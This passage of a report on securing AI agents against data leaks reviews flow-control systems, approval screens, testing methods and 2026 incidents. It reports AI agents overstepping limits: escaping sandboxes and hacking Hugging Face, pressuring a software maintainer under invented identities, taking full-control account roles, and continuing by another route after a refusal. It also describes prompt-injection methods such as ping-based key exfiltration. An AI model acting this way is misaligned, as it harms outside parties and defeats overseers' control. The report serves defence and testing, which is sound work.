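4. If it finds no answer, it asks the user. It stores the reply unless the user chose to allow the release "just once".
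5. It logs every release, so that it can restore the label if the recipient later sends the data back.

Suppose the agent gives an airline the user's passport number to check in for a flight. The user later asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. GAAP has logged that the airline has the passport number, so it treats the confirmation as possibly containing the number and checks whether the friend may receive the number.

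GAAP assumes that an attacker may control everything the model writes, and it treats the model's provider as one more recipient that needs permission. Data the model sends by mistake therefore has to pass the same check as data sent in an attack, which closes the gap in the second row of Microsoft's table.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and none made GAAP disclose private data without permission. When they used a second model as a judge, five of the seven attacks succeeded on at least some tasks. GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent, but did 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more unexpected steps. Across the two benchmarks, it cost 2.9 times as much to run, and the average time per task rose from 28 seconds to 188, which would be tiresome for someone waiting for a reply.

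Remembering the answers reduced the number of questions from 3.8 to 1.5 per task over 100 tasks. One early task needed seven questions instead of 57. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because 80 of the tasks were variations on the other 20 and reused the same tools and data.

GAAP protects only confidentiality, so a hijacked agent could still delete files. Users also have to keep private data out of their requests, for example by writing "given my age" instead of the number. Stored permissions can go out of date. GAAP labels a file's contents with the file's location, so if Alex lets a client receive a forecast file in May, the same permission covers whatever that file contains in June. Alex can revoke the permission but has to remember that it exists.

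Yan's study gives another reason for caution, because participants who set standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those who approved each action. Before the simulated day began, the participants with rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. They set 81% of their rules to "ask", and when a prompt was for an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people without rules.

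The study compared whole designs, so it cannot show why this happened. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that the rules were already protecting them. Whatever the reason, fewer prompts did not make people more careful. People may find it easier to give a lasting answer about one item and one recipient, as GAAP requires, than about "sending information" in general. Stanley and colleagues automated most of the answers in their tests, so their results don't show how real users would respond.

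### Planning around the rules

An agent that is given the rules can also avoid some approval requests by doing the task a different way. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, added this ability to FIDES and called the result Prudentia. The planning model is given the label of its conversation and the policy for each tool. Before it opens a hidden variable, it has to explain why it needs the contents and list the actions it expects to take afterwards.

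Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an untrusted item, which means treating it as trusted. Suppose a to-do list in an email contains ten jobs, each of which needs a trusted conversation. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, the user has to approve all ten actions, but endorsing the email first reduces this to one approval. That approval is riskier because any attacker's instruction hidden in the list also becomes trusted, so the user has to read the whole list.

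The team decided against a similar option for confidentiality, which would have let the user declassify an item once for all later uses. They argue that whether to share private information depends on the situation, so the user should approve each release. GAAP stores such decisions by default, but limits each one to a single recipient.

Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals each agent needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed, assuming that the user always agreed. With the model o3-mini:

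- an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average across the benchmark;
- adding basic label checks reduced this to 32.4;
- FIDES, which hides untrusted data in variables, needed 18.8.

Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was clearest with another model, o4-mini. Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals to FIDES's 36.8, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73% versus 76%).

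On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. However, the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text, as it would for many of Alex's emails.

These counts also depend on the assumption in the second row of Microsoft's table. Kolluri and colleagues let the agent release data without asking when the conversation is trusted, and they say their method does not address a model's misunderstandings. A company that also wants to catch mistakes should expect more approval prompts.

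### Prompts in a working day

Suppose Alex's assistant takes 120 outgoing actions a day. In 84 of them, every recipient is already allowed to read everything the assistant is sending. The other 36 would send someone data they aren't already allowed to read, but 24 of those repeat a release Alex has already decided on. The table uses these illustrative numbers and allows 33 seconds for each decision, the median time with a detailed approval screen tested in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026).

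| When the software asks | Prompts a day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before every outgoing action | 120 | 66 minutes |
| When someone would newly see the data | 36 | 20 minutes |
| When someone would newly see the data and Alex has not already decided | 12 | 7 minutes |

Nobody will spend an hour a day on approvals, but seven minutes is realistic.

The saving in time is larger than the gain in attention. Suppose Alex does as well as Anthropic's testers, refusing 17% of bad requests among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. With 120 prompts in one session, the chance of refusing a bad request that could appear anywhere is:

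(50 × 0.17 + 70 × 0.05) / 120 = 10%

With 12 prompts, the share of bad requests Alex catches rises only to 17%, so Alex would still approve about five in six. The time saved is useful mainly because it lets Alex read a better screen.

### What the approver needs to see

In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and the approval prompt does not show what the file contains.

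The researchers tested four screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% |
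| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. People did better with the last screen than with the log, but the study was too small to rule out chance. They did poorly with both when the data had passed through several files, approving 7 of 30 such requests with each. As in Yan's study, bad requests were far more common than they would be at work, so real approvers would probably miss more of them.

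The best screen quoted the user's original restriction, named the exact file and recipient, stated the combined effect in one sentence, and linked that statement to the steps behind it. The facts came from software that recorded the agent's actions, because an agent's own account could be wrong or manipulated. Li and colleagues similarly found that warnings work best when they interrupt people and are easy to check. For the reply to Marco, a screen could show:

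| Question | Answer on the screen |
|---|---|
| Who would newly see something? | Marco |
| What would Marco learn? | Sales are "up about 11%" |
| Where did it come from? | Priya's email, which only Alex and Priya may read |
| What did Alex ask for? | "Deal with the unanswered emails" |
| Did untrusted text influence the reply? | No, both emails came from colleagues |
| Can Alex undo it? | No, not once Marco has read it |

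The line about undoing follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. The screen should let Alex refuse, remove the sentence or send the reply this once, with permanent permission as a separate choice. The figures are Priya's, so the company might ask Priya instead.

A refusal also has to apply to the agent's later attempts. One practitioner in that study refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. GAAP avoids this by recording which item and recipient each refusal covers. If Alex refuses to share the figures with Marco by email, the agent can't send them to him through a chat tool either, provided that the software recognises both addresses as Marco's.

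## Testing the controls and checking them in operation

A settings file records what someone meant to block, which may differ from what the software blocks. Alex's company should try to get data past its controls before relying on them, and keep trying once the assistant is in use.

### An acceptance test

The company can test a copy of the assistant that has invented data and test accounts. The tester:

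1. tries every channel in the inventory from inside the sandbox, with the agent's own permissions;
2. sends decoy data towards each sink;
3. runs prompt-injection tests with the checks on, and again with them off;
4. runs ordinary tasks and counts what the checks block;
5. repeats the test after every change of configuration.

A script is better than the model for step 1, because the model may decline to try a channel or not think of it. On each channel, the script should try one permitted and one forbidden destination. If both fail, the sandbox may have lost its connection, so the test doesn't show that the control blocked the forbidden one. The tester also has to look for the data at the receiving end, since a program can report an error after the data has arrived.

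In step 2, the tester uses a different decoy for each sink, so that any decoy that gets out shows which route it took. For instance, the tester could put invented sales figures in an email from a test account standing in for Priya, then ask the assistant to reply to a second test account standing in for Marco. The software should hold the reply, even if the assistant has turned the figures into a percentage.

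The tester can run the attacks with the checks off to see whether the attacks work at all. Recent models such as GPT-5.5 can resist every AgentDojo attack without protection, so if no attack succeeds with the checks on, that may not be evidence that the checks work. To test the checks alone, the tester can leave out the model and submit the tool calls that a hijacked agent would make. Runs without checks still need an outer boundary that has already passed step 1.

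Before step 4, someone should confirm that every task is possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that when a target is offline or a task can't be completed, agents often look for other ways to finish, which makes them more likely to go outside the permitted scope. Impossible tasks also make the checks look more obstructive than they are.

Step 5 is easy to neglect. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that gaps often open by accident, through human error or through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. A new tool, a new model or an edited allowlist should therefore trigger a full test. A script can retry the forbidden connections from step 1 much more often than the full test is run. Anthropic asks the organisations that test its unreleased models to verify the network configuration before every evaluation.

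### What to measure

The table defines five measures and gives invented results for Alex's assistant. The example assumes 300 attempted leaks, and 100 ordinary tasks in which the assistant made 400 legitimate data transfers.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks per attempt | Decoys that reached someone not entitled to them, divided by attempts | 0 of 300 |
| Utility | Ordinary tasks completed, divided by tasks tried | 79%, or 88% with the checks off |
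| Legitimate flows blocked | Permitted transfers that the software stopped, divided by all permitted transfers | 12 of 400, or 3% |
| Approvals per task | Requests for approval, divided by tasks tried | 36 for 100 tasks, or 0.36 |
| Time to detection | Time from the data leaving to the first alert | 4 minutes |

The company should calculate the leak rate separately for each channel. If 290 attempts through web requests all fail and 10 attempts through images all succeed, the overall rate is only 3.3%, but the rate for images is 100%.

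Utility with the checks on should be compared with utility with them off, because some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to security. The count of approvals should include those for tasks the assistant never finished, since those approvals took up Alex's time too.

Time to detection is hard to measure, because a system that blocks every attempt never has a leak to detect. The tester can loosen one rule on purpose, let a decoy out and measure how long it takes someone to notice. The tester should also record the time until someone stops the agent, which can be much longer.

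### What zero leaks can prove

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of causing a leak, and the attempts are independent. The chance of *n* attempts without a leak is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

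| Attempts, none of which leaked | Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks per 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A run of 300 trials without a leak is compatible with a leak rate as high as 1%. At that rate, an assistant attacked once a day would leak data three or four times a year. A single leak in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the leak rate to about 1.6%.

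The formula suits models, which may respond differently each time, better than it suits fixed rules. Lan and colleagues' allowlist let nothing out in 30 runs, which by itself is consistent with a leak rate of 10%. But a working proxy applies the same rule on every attempt and will refuse the same forbidden host each time, so thirty runs are more useful if each tries a different route.

The trials also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Sending the same planted email 300 times reveals a lot about that email but little about others. Similarly, 300 runs that share one sandbox configuration count as only one test of that configuration.

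### Attackers who adapt

The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker can choose different ones. Suppose one in 200 wordings of a planted instruction gets past the checks every time. A tester who tries 300 wordings at random has a 22% chance of finding none that work (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). An attacker who keeps trying will need about 200 attempts on average to find one, and can then reuse it.

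The company therefore also needs a test by someone who knows the rules and changes tactics after each failure. The results should state how much effort the tester made, since failing for a month is much stronger evidence that the controls work than failing for an hour.

Models can do some of this work. Anthropic advises evaluators to have the model being tested look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the test closely, and the sandbox should have no internet access and ideally sit inside a second sandbox. This advice is mainly for laboratories testing models with strong hacking skills, but Alex's company could run a similar exercise on a copy of its assistant.

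Another useful test is to switch off one control at a time and repeat step 1. If data gets out when the proxy is off, the company is depending on the proxy alone, however many other controls it has listed.

### Boundaries that failed in 2026

Several AI laboratories found during 2026 that boundaries they relied on were open or could be broken. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

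Anthropic discovered the incidents only after searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did in each run. The search missed one set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. The set contained a fourth incident, which happened in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that the transcripts contain no other similar incident, although the first scan would have missed a connection that left no trace in the text. The earlier search went wrong because it left out some of the runs at risk, so a low count is less reassuring if the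 search may not have covered all of them.

The same outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests in all four cases. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that Meta disclosed similar incidents, also tied to Irregular's testing. Thousands of runs in one supplier's environments can share a fault, so they provide far less reassurance than the same number of independent trials.

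Anthropic had already set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security drive that began in April. Anthropic says that work missed evaluations, especially outside partners' evaluations. An inventory limited to the company's own machines would have the same gap.

OpenAI's case was different because its agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. According to OpenAI's report, some agents had reached the internet by 26 May. On 8 July, agents in cybersecurity tests got online again and went on to compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its internal systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. It acknowledged that some earlier signals could have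 led to a faster response.

In a smaller breach on 20 September, an agent in training got limited internet access through a fault in how name lookups were handled. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The agent was still running more than two hours after that. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) puts the total time taken to stop it at two and a half hours.

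| Boundary failure | Time to detection |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, January | About seven months |
| OpenAI, July | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Less than 15 minutes |

The incidents differ too much for the table to measure progress precisely. Still, OpenAI expanded its monitoring between July and September, and the difference between 11 days and 15 minutes is large.

The September delay came mostly after detection. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said in August that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule covered the September alert, stopping the agent took about five times as long as it should have. A company that measures only the time to its first alert would miss this problem.

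### What the laboratories changed

In August, OpenAI redesigned its network controls so that an attacker or agent could not reach the internet just by compromising one workload or supporting service. It also began removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing permanent access rights.

The September breach happened while OpenAI was still making these changes, so some routes evidently remained open after the company announced a stronger boundary. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocking layers.

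OpenAI went further later in October, when Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments and the use of the company's strongest models to attack their boundaries. Those models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. It is worrying that earlier precautions had left so many weaknesses, but this is also good evidence for testing with capable attackers.

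OpenAI now runs such tests continually. It has also built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. In September, more than two hours passed between the start of human review and the halt. If the staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster way to stop the output would have helped little.

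Anthropic added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks its partners to allow only the connection to the model, unless a test needs others, and to keep the access keys outside the environment.

Its advice on prompts follows from the July incidents. A prompt should state a boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that the model has no access. If that claim turns out to be false, the model may conclude that the systems it can reach are part of the exercise. A clear instruction is useful, but it does not replace the network boundary.

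Alex's assistant can't work offline because it needs the mail server and the web, but it can still use some parts of these changes, namely independent layers, repeated tests and a tested way to stop the agent. The company should also keep a dated record of each test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a stricter requirement, that a laboratory must have structured safety documentation before it continues a frontier reinforcement learning run.

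### Comparing network records with transcripts

A transcript that includes only what the agent reported is a poor record of where data went. Programs the agent starts may make connections that never appear in the transcript, and the agent's description may be wrong.

In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic at first took such statements as evidence of what its models believed. After further experiments, it decided that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion and that it should not have relied only on what they wrote. It also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A record of connections to public addresses would have shown that the model was reaching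 the real internet, whatever it wrote.

A company can make the comparison as follows:

1. A proxy or firewall outside the sandbox records the time, destination and size of each connection and, where possible, the program that made it. The agent has no permission to change this record.
2. The application separately records each tool call before it runs.
3. Software matches the two records by time and task.
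4. Someone investigates whatever does not match.

| Tool calls | Network record | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| A web search | A short connection to the search service | Nothing, if the destination and size are normal |
| None | A connection to an unfamiliar server | Which program made it, and what it sent |
| A 2 KB email | 40 MB sent to the mail server | Whether the message had attachments, or another program used the connection |
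| An upload to the file store | No connection | Whether the call failed, or the data left by a route that the proxy does not record |

The last row may indicate a channel missing from the inventory, though it can look like just a failed call. The second row often has an innocent cause, such as an installed package checking for updates. Connections recorded during the audit period help separate routine traffic from traffic that needs an explanation.

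This comparison would have quickly exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests, because an environment that is supposed to be offline should have no outside connections. Alex's assistant makes many legitimate connections, so an improper one will be harder to spot in its network record. That record also doesn't show who received an email or gained access to a shared document. The company needs the mail server's list of recipients for the first and the file store's access record for the second.

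Transcripts still help explain why a connection happened, and they sometimes give an earlier warning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers. Recording connections takes much less, so even a company that can review only a sample of transcripts should keep network records for every run.

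OpenAI is also adding decoys and automatic probes to its research systems to check regularly that the controls still work. Alex's company could do the same on a small scale by having a script attempt one forbidden connection an hour. If the attempt succeeds, or fails without appearing in the log, someone should stop the assistant until they know why.

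## Is controlling data flows easier than judging intent?

Flow control is easier to test than intent judgment. A tester can run a script that tries to send data to a forbidden server and see whether the data arrives. To test an overseer that judges intent, someone first has to decide what the user meant to allow, and people may disagree about that. Whether flow control is easier overall depends on how well each kind of overseer resists manipulation, how often it is wrong, which harms it covers, how much useful work it blocks, and whether anyone can check its decisions afterwards.

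### Deciding without relying on the attacker's text

In March 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should limit what a deceived agent can do, because they cannot rely on filters to recognise every deception. Planted text that reads like an ordinary work email is as hard to recognise as a lie, and filters often lack the context they need. For example, the restructuring email that researchers used against ChatGPT mentioned materials that the recipient had supposedly flagged at a meeting the previous Thursday. A filter that reads only the email can't check whether that happened.

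OpenAI compares the agent to a support worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie and some workers will believe them, so the company caps refunds in software. The cap limits the loss even if the worker never spots the lie. OpenAI's check on web addresses, Safe Url, likewise applies whether or not the agent believed the email.

This is a strong argument against relying on filters for incoming text. It is weaker against a reviewer that judges the agent's actions, because such a reviewer may not need to know whether the email was deceptive. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells an agent to post a project's secret settings to a web address "for validation". The reviewer in auto mode never reads the file. It has enough reason to block the request because the agent is trying to send secrets to an outside address and the user didn't ask for this.

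OpenAI also reports that most of the attacks it knows about fail because the model refuses to comply. It expects the most intelligent models to resist social engineering better than people, but says using one won't always be practical or affordable.

Shim and colleagues tested what happens when a model makes decisions about privacy while reading an attacker's messages. In their running example, an agent holds a man's mental health diagnosis and his former wife tries to get it. A detailed prompt tells the agent to obtain consent whenever someone requests private information. The researchers got around the prompt in three ways, using only ordinary requests:

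- The former wife shares a page and asks the agent to fill in its section, so the agent treats the disclosure as teamwork.
- She lists real and invented facts about the man and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones, which reveals that the rest are true.
- She emails the agent to ask for a one-word reply, while a shared page asks it to write down the details.

The researchers' own system, FLOWSEAL, does not need the agent to recognise any of these as a request for private data. It labels each record with its owner, using information such as email senders and file permissions. Software outside the agent's conversation then intercepts every attempt to write or share something, and allows data to go to recipients the owner trusts. For an unknown recipient, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". The table shows the share of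 private items that leaked.

| Attack | With the detailed prompt | With FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting invented facts | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splitting the request across two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FLOWSEAL completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks. The best of the five other defences completed 75.9%, but it leaked 31.8% of private items in the shared-page attack. The detailed prompt completed only 44.7%, so FLOWSEAL was more useful than the prompt as well as safer.

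However, labels alone would not have produced these results, because FLOWSEAL still relies on a model to decide what to release. When the researchers replaced that model's answer with a fixed "blocked", the agent completed no ordinary tasks. With a fixed "safe", the shared-page attack leaked 24.9% of private items. The model's task is still narrower than judging intent, since it only has to decide whether a text draws on certain records. The attacker also cannot converse with it.

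FLOWSEAL also assumes an honest agent and no prompt injection, so the tests provide no evidence about hijacked agents. When owners were willing to consent, agents using FLOWSEAL shared only 32.7% of the items that the recipient should have received, compared with 61% to 86% for agents using four other defences, mainly because the FLOWSEAL agents asked for consent less often.

### How often action reviewers are wrong

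Most of the evidence about judging intent before an action runs comes from coding products. In Anthropic's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project run without review. For most other actions, a reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length about any it flagged. The second stage cut the share of ordinary actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

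*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, and the reviewer considers only requests to act outside it. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three.

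Two outside teams tested such reviewers on harder cases from AmPermBench, a set of 128 system administration tasks in which the user's request leaves unclear what the agent may do. For instance, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files it may delete. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested later versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Alibaba's Qwen Code.

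| Test | Bad actions approved | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: overeager actions from real sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: invented overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: invented prompt injections | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues: unclear requests | 81% | 32% of reviewed actions |
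| Yang and colleagues: unclear requests, three products | 54–93% | 10–37% |

Anthropic and OpenAI used their own employees' work to measure how often legitimate actions were blocked. OpenAI's figure of 0.7% covers only attacks that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload files. It would be 9.8% if it also counted deletions and tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they were not serious.

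The alarming results from AmPermBench reflect missing information in the requests as much as poor judgment by the reviewers. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of the agent's tools. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the reviewer this. Stronger models did not help. In Codex, a stronger reviewer approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, while the usual one approved 77.

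Stating the rule helped much more. When the researchers added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could change, the three reviewers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the share of legitimate actions they blocked fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. When the agents themselves received the sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These are best-case results because the researchers took the sentences from the answer key, while a user who writes a rule in a hurry will leave things out.

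A reviewer also needs facts about whatever the agent is trying to change. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier tool call. In a separate test with nine models, reviewers that had the rules but not the tool results missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they had the results. Yet auto mode's reviewer does not see tool results, so it is harder to manipulate but has less information. Ordinary software can partly solve this by looking up specific facts and giving them to the reviewer. Auto mode now does this for some actions, for example by checking whether a repository is public before the agent pushes code to it.

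Reviewers, like network boundaries, also need complete coverage. Ji and colleagues found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached auto mode's reviewer, because they were file edits inside the project. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying files to get the same effect.

The evidence from deliberate attacks is mixed. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, to attack the reviewer with invented cases. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19%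 of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, which also keeps the sandbox on. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead their reviewer and warn users not to treat it as a guarantee, or as protection against a model that hides its aims.

### Both methods on the same test

These error rates are hard to compare with results for flow control because the tests used different tasks. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of defence through the same test. For each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, their software generated tool calls that the task did not need and recorded whether each defence would allow them. Some of these were the calls that the benchmark's attackers want the agent to make.

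The table compares CaMeL, which controls data flows, with two defences that use a model to judge each call. Permission Assistant is a research system that judges a call from the user's request. All three used the model Sonnet 5 to make their decisions.

| Defence | Attacks whose calls it would allow | Legitimate calls refused | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 16 of 609 (2.6%) | 32% | 21.6 points |
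| Permission Assistant | 25 of 609 (4.1%) | 5% | 11.3 points |
| Claude Code auto mode | 74 of 581 (12.7%) | 1–3% | 3.4 points |

CaMeL left the fewest openings but blocked far more of the useful work, and FIDES blocked a similar amount in its own tests. Permission Assistant came close to CaMeL's security while blocking about half as much useful work. On a broader measure of unneeded permissions, the difference between Permission Assistant and CaMeL was too small to be reliable.

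Auto mode's result is the least certain. Anthropic built it for coding, which AgentDojo does not cover, and the researchers could test it only on calls they got its agent to propose. The test also measured what each defence would permit, so it does not show how many attacks would have succeeded.

One task shows how the two approaches fail differently. A user asked the agent to adjust the rent according to a landlord's notice, which raised it from 1,100 to 1,200. CaMeL refused the correct payment, probably because the amount came from a file that an outsider could have written. Permission Assistant allowed 1,200 and refused 0, 0.01 and 12,000. But it had not read the notice, so it may have been judging which amounts were plausible for rent, and it might have allowed 1,300 if a false notice had given that amount.

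Flow decisions are usually easier to audit. If FIDES blocks a reply, an auditor can look up the labels, the recipient and the rule, and reach the same decision by hand. A model's verdict on the same action may change when someone asks again. Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's reviewer in three rounds, and it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. CaMeL isn't perfectly repeatable either, because a model writes its plans. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, two runs of CaMeL agreed on 97–98% of calls, compared with about 95–96% for auto mode.

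A reviewer's written reasons can still help an auditor. Codex's reviewer separately rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how much damage it could do. From these ratings, Yang and colleagues found that the reviewer had approved 16 actions it rated as poorly authorised. In 15 of them, its explanation described the action as reversible, limited or small. The reviewer had taken the rule on authorisation into account, but its assessment of the risk overrode it. A developer can correct that by making the rule binding.

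### Harms that involve no private data

The best argument for judging intent is that many harmful actions don't leak any data. Auto mode has stopped several such actions inside Anthropic. In one case, Claude tried to shut down programs and delete jobs, which would have destroyed work in progress on hundreds of processors. In another, a user asked for permission to view billing records, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. A rule about who may read data would not stop either action. A rule against acting on untrusted text would stop them only if text from an attacker had prompted them.

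The same is true of payments and code. An agent can pay the right supplier twice, or add a flaw to a program in the repository it is supposed to work in. In both cases, the recipient is correct and no secret leaves. A reviewer might notice the second payment if it can see the first. It may be less likely to catch the flawed code, because auto mode leaves edits inside a project for people to check later.

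A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, shows how much harm an agent can attempt through a permitted connection. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in 2026, and in 10 runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

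The agents used open internet access that AISI had given them on purpose, and they did not break out of their sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has for something outside its task. By contrast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had to defeat security controls first.

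Confidentiality labels would have helped little here, because the malicious code the agent wrote was not private data. A short list of permitted sites could have prevented much of the activity, and AISI now intends to justify each grant of internet access. Outbound traffic also helped AISI's security team detect the activity, when they noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. But staff couldn't tell from the traffic what the agent was trying to do. They learned that by reading its actions, after it had already contacted real people.

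As in AmPermBench, some limits were unstated. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet this way or to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI notes that this does not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

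### The judgements inside flow rules

Flow control removes the need to judge intent at the moment of action, but only because people have made similar judgements earlier. When software treats the recipients of Priya's email as its permitted readers, it relies on her having chosen them deliberately. A policy of trusting colleagues' emails reflects someone's opinion of those colleagues, and an exception reflects Alex's opinion of a particular release.

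These earlier judgements can be wrong. Claude Code once allowed the agent to run ping, a command that checks whether another computer responds, without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a researcher exploited this by hiding instructions in a code file. The instructions led the agent to read secret keys and use ping to leak them through a name lookup. The software applied its rule correctly, but whoever wrote the rule had misjudged what ping could do.

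The same paper explains why such rules are harder to write for agents than for phones. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose its permissions once. An agent's task changes with every request, so someone or something has to turn each request into a set of permissions. In CaMeL, a model does this when it writes the plan, so CaMeL also depends on the model's interpretation of the user's intent.

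Making the judgement earlier still has advantages. People can take their time over it, ask a colleague and test the result. They don't have an attacker's message in front of them, and they aren't deciding for the fiftieth time that day, when approvers miss most bad requests. If they find a mistake, they can correct it for every later action. But one bad rule can also affect thousands of actions before anyone notices, and a rule can't account for circumstances its author didn't expect.

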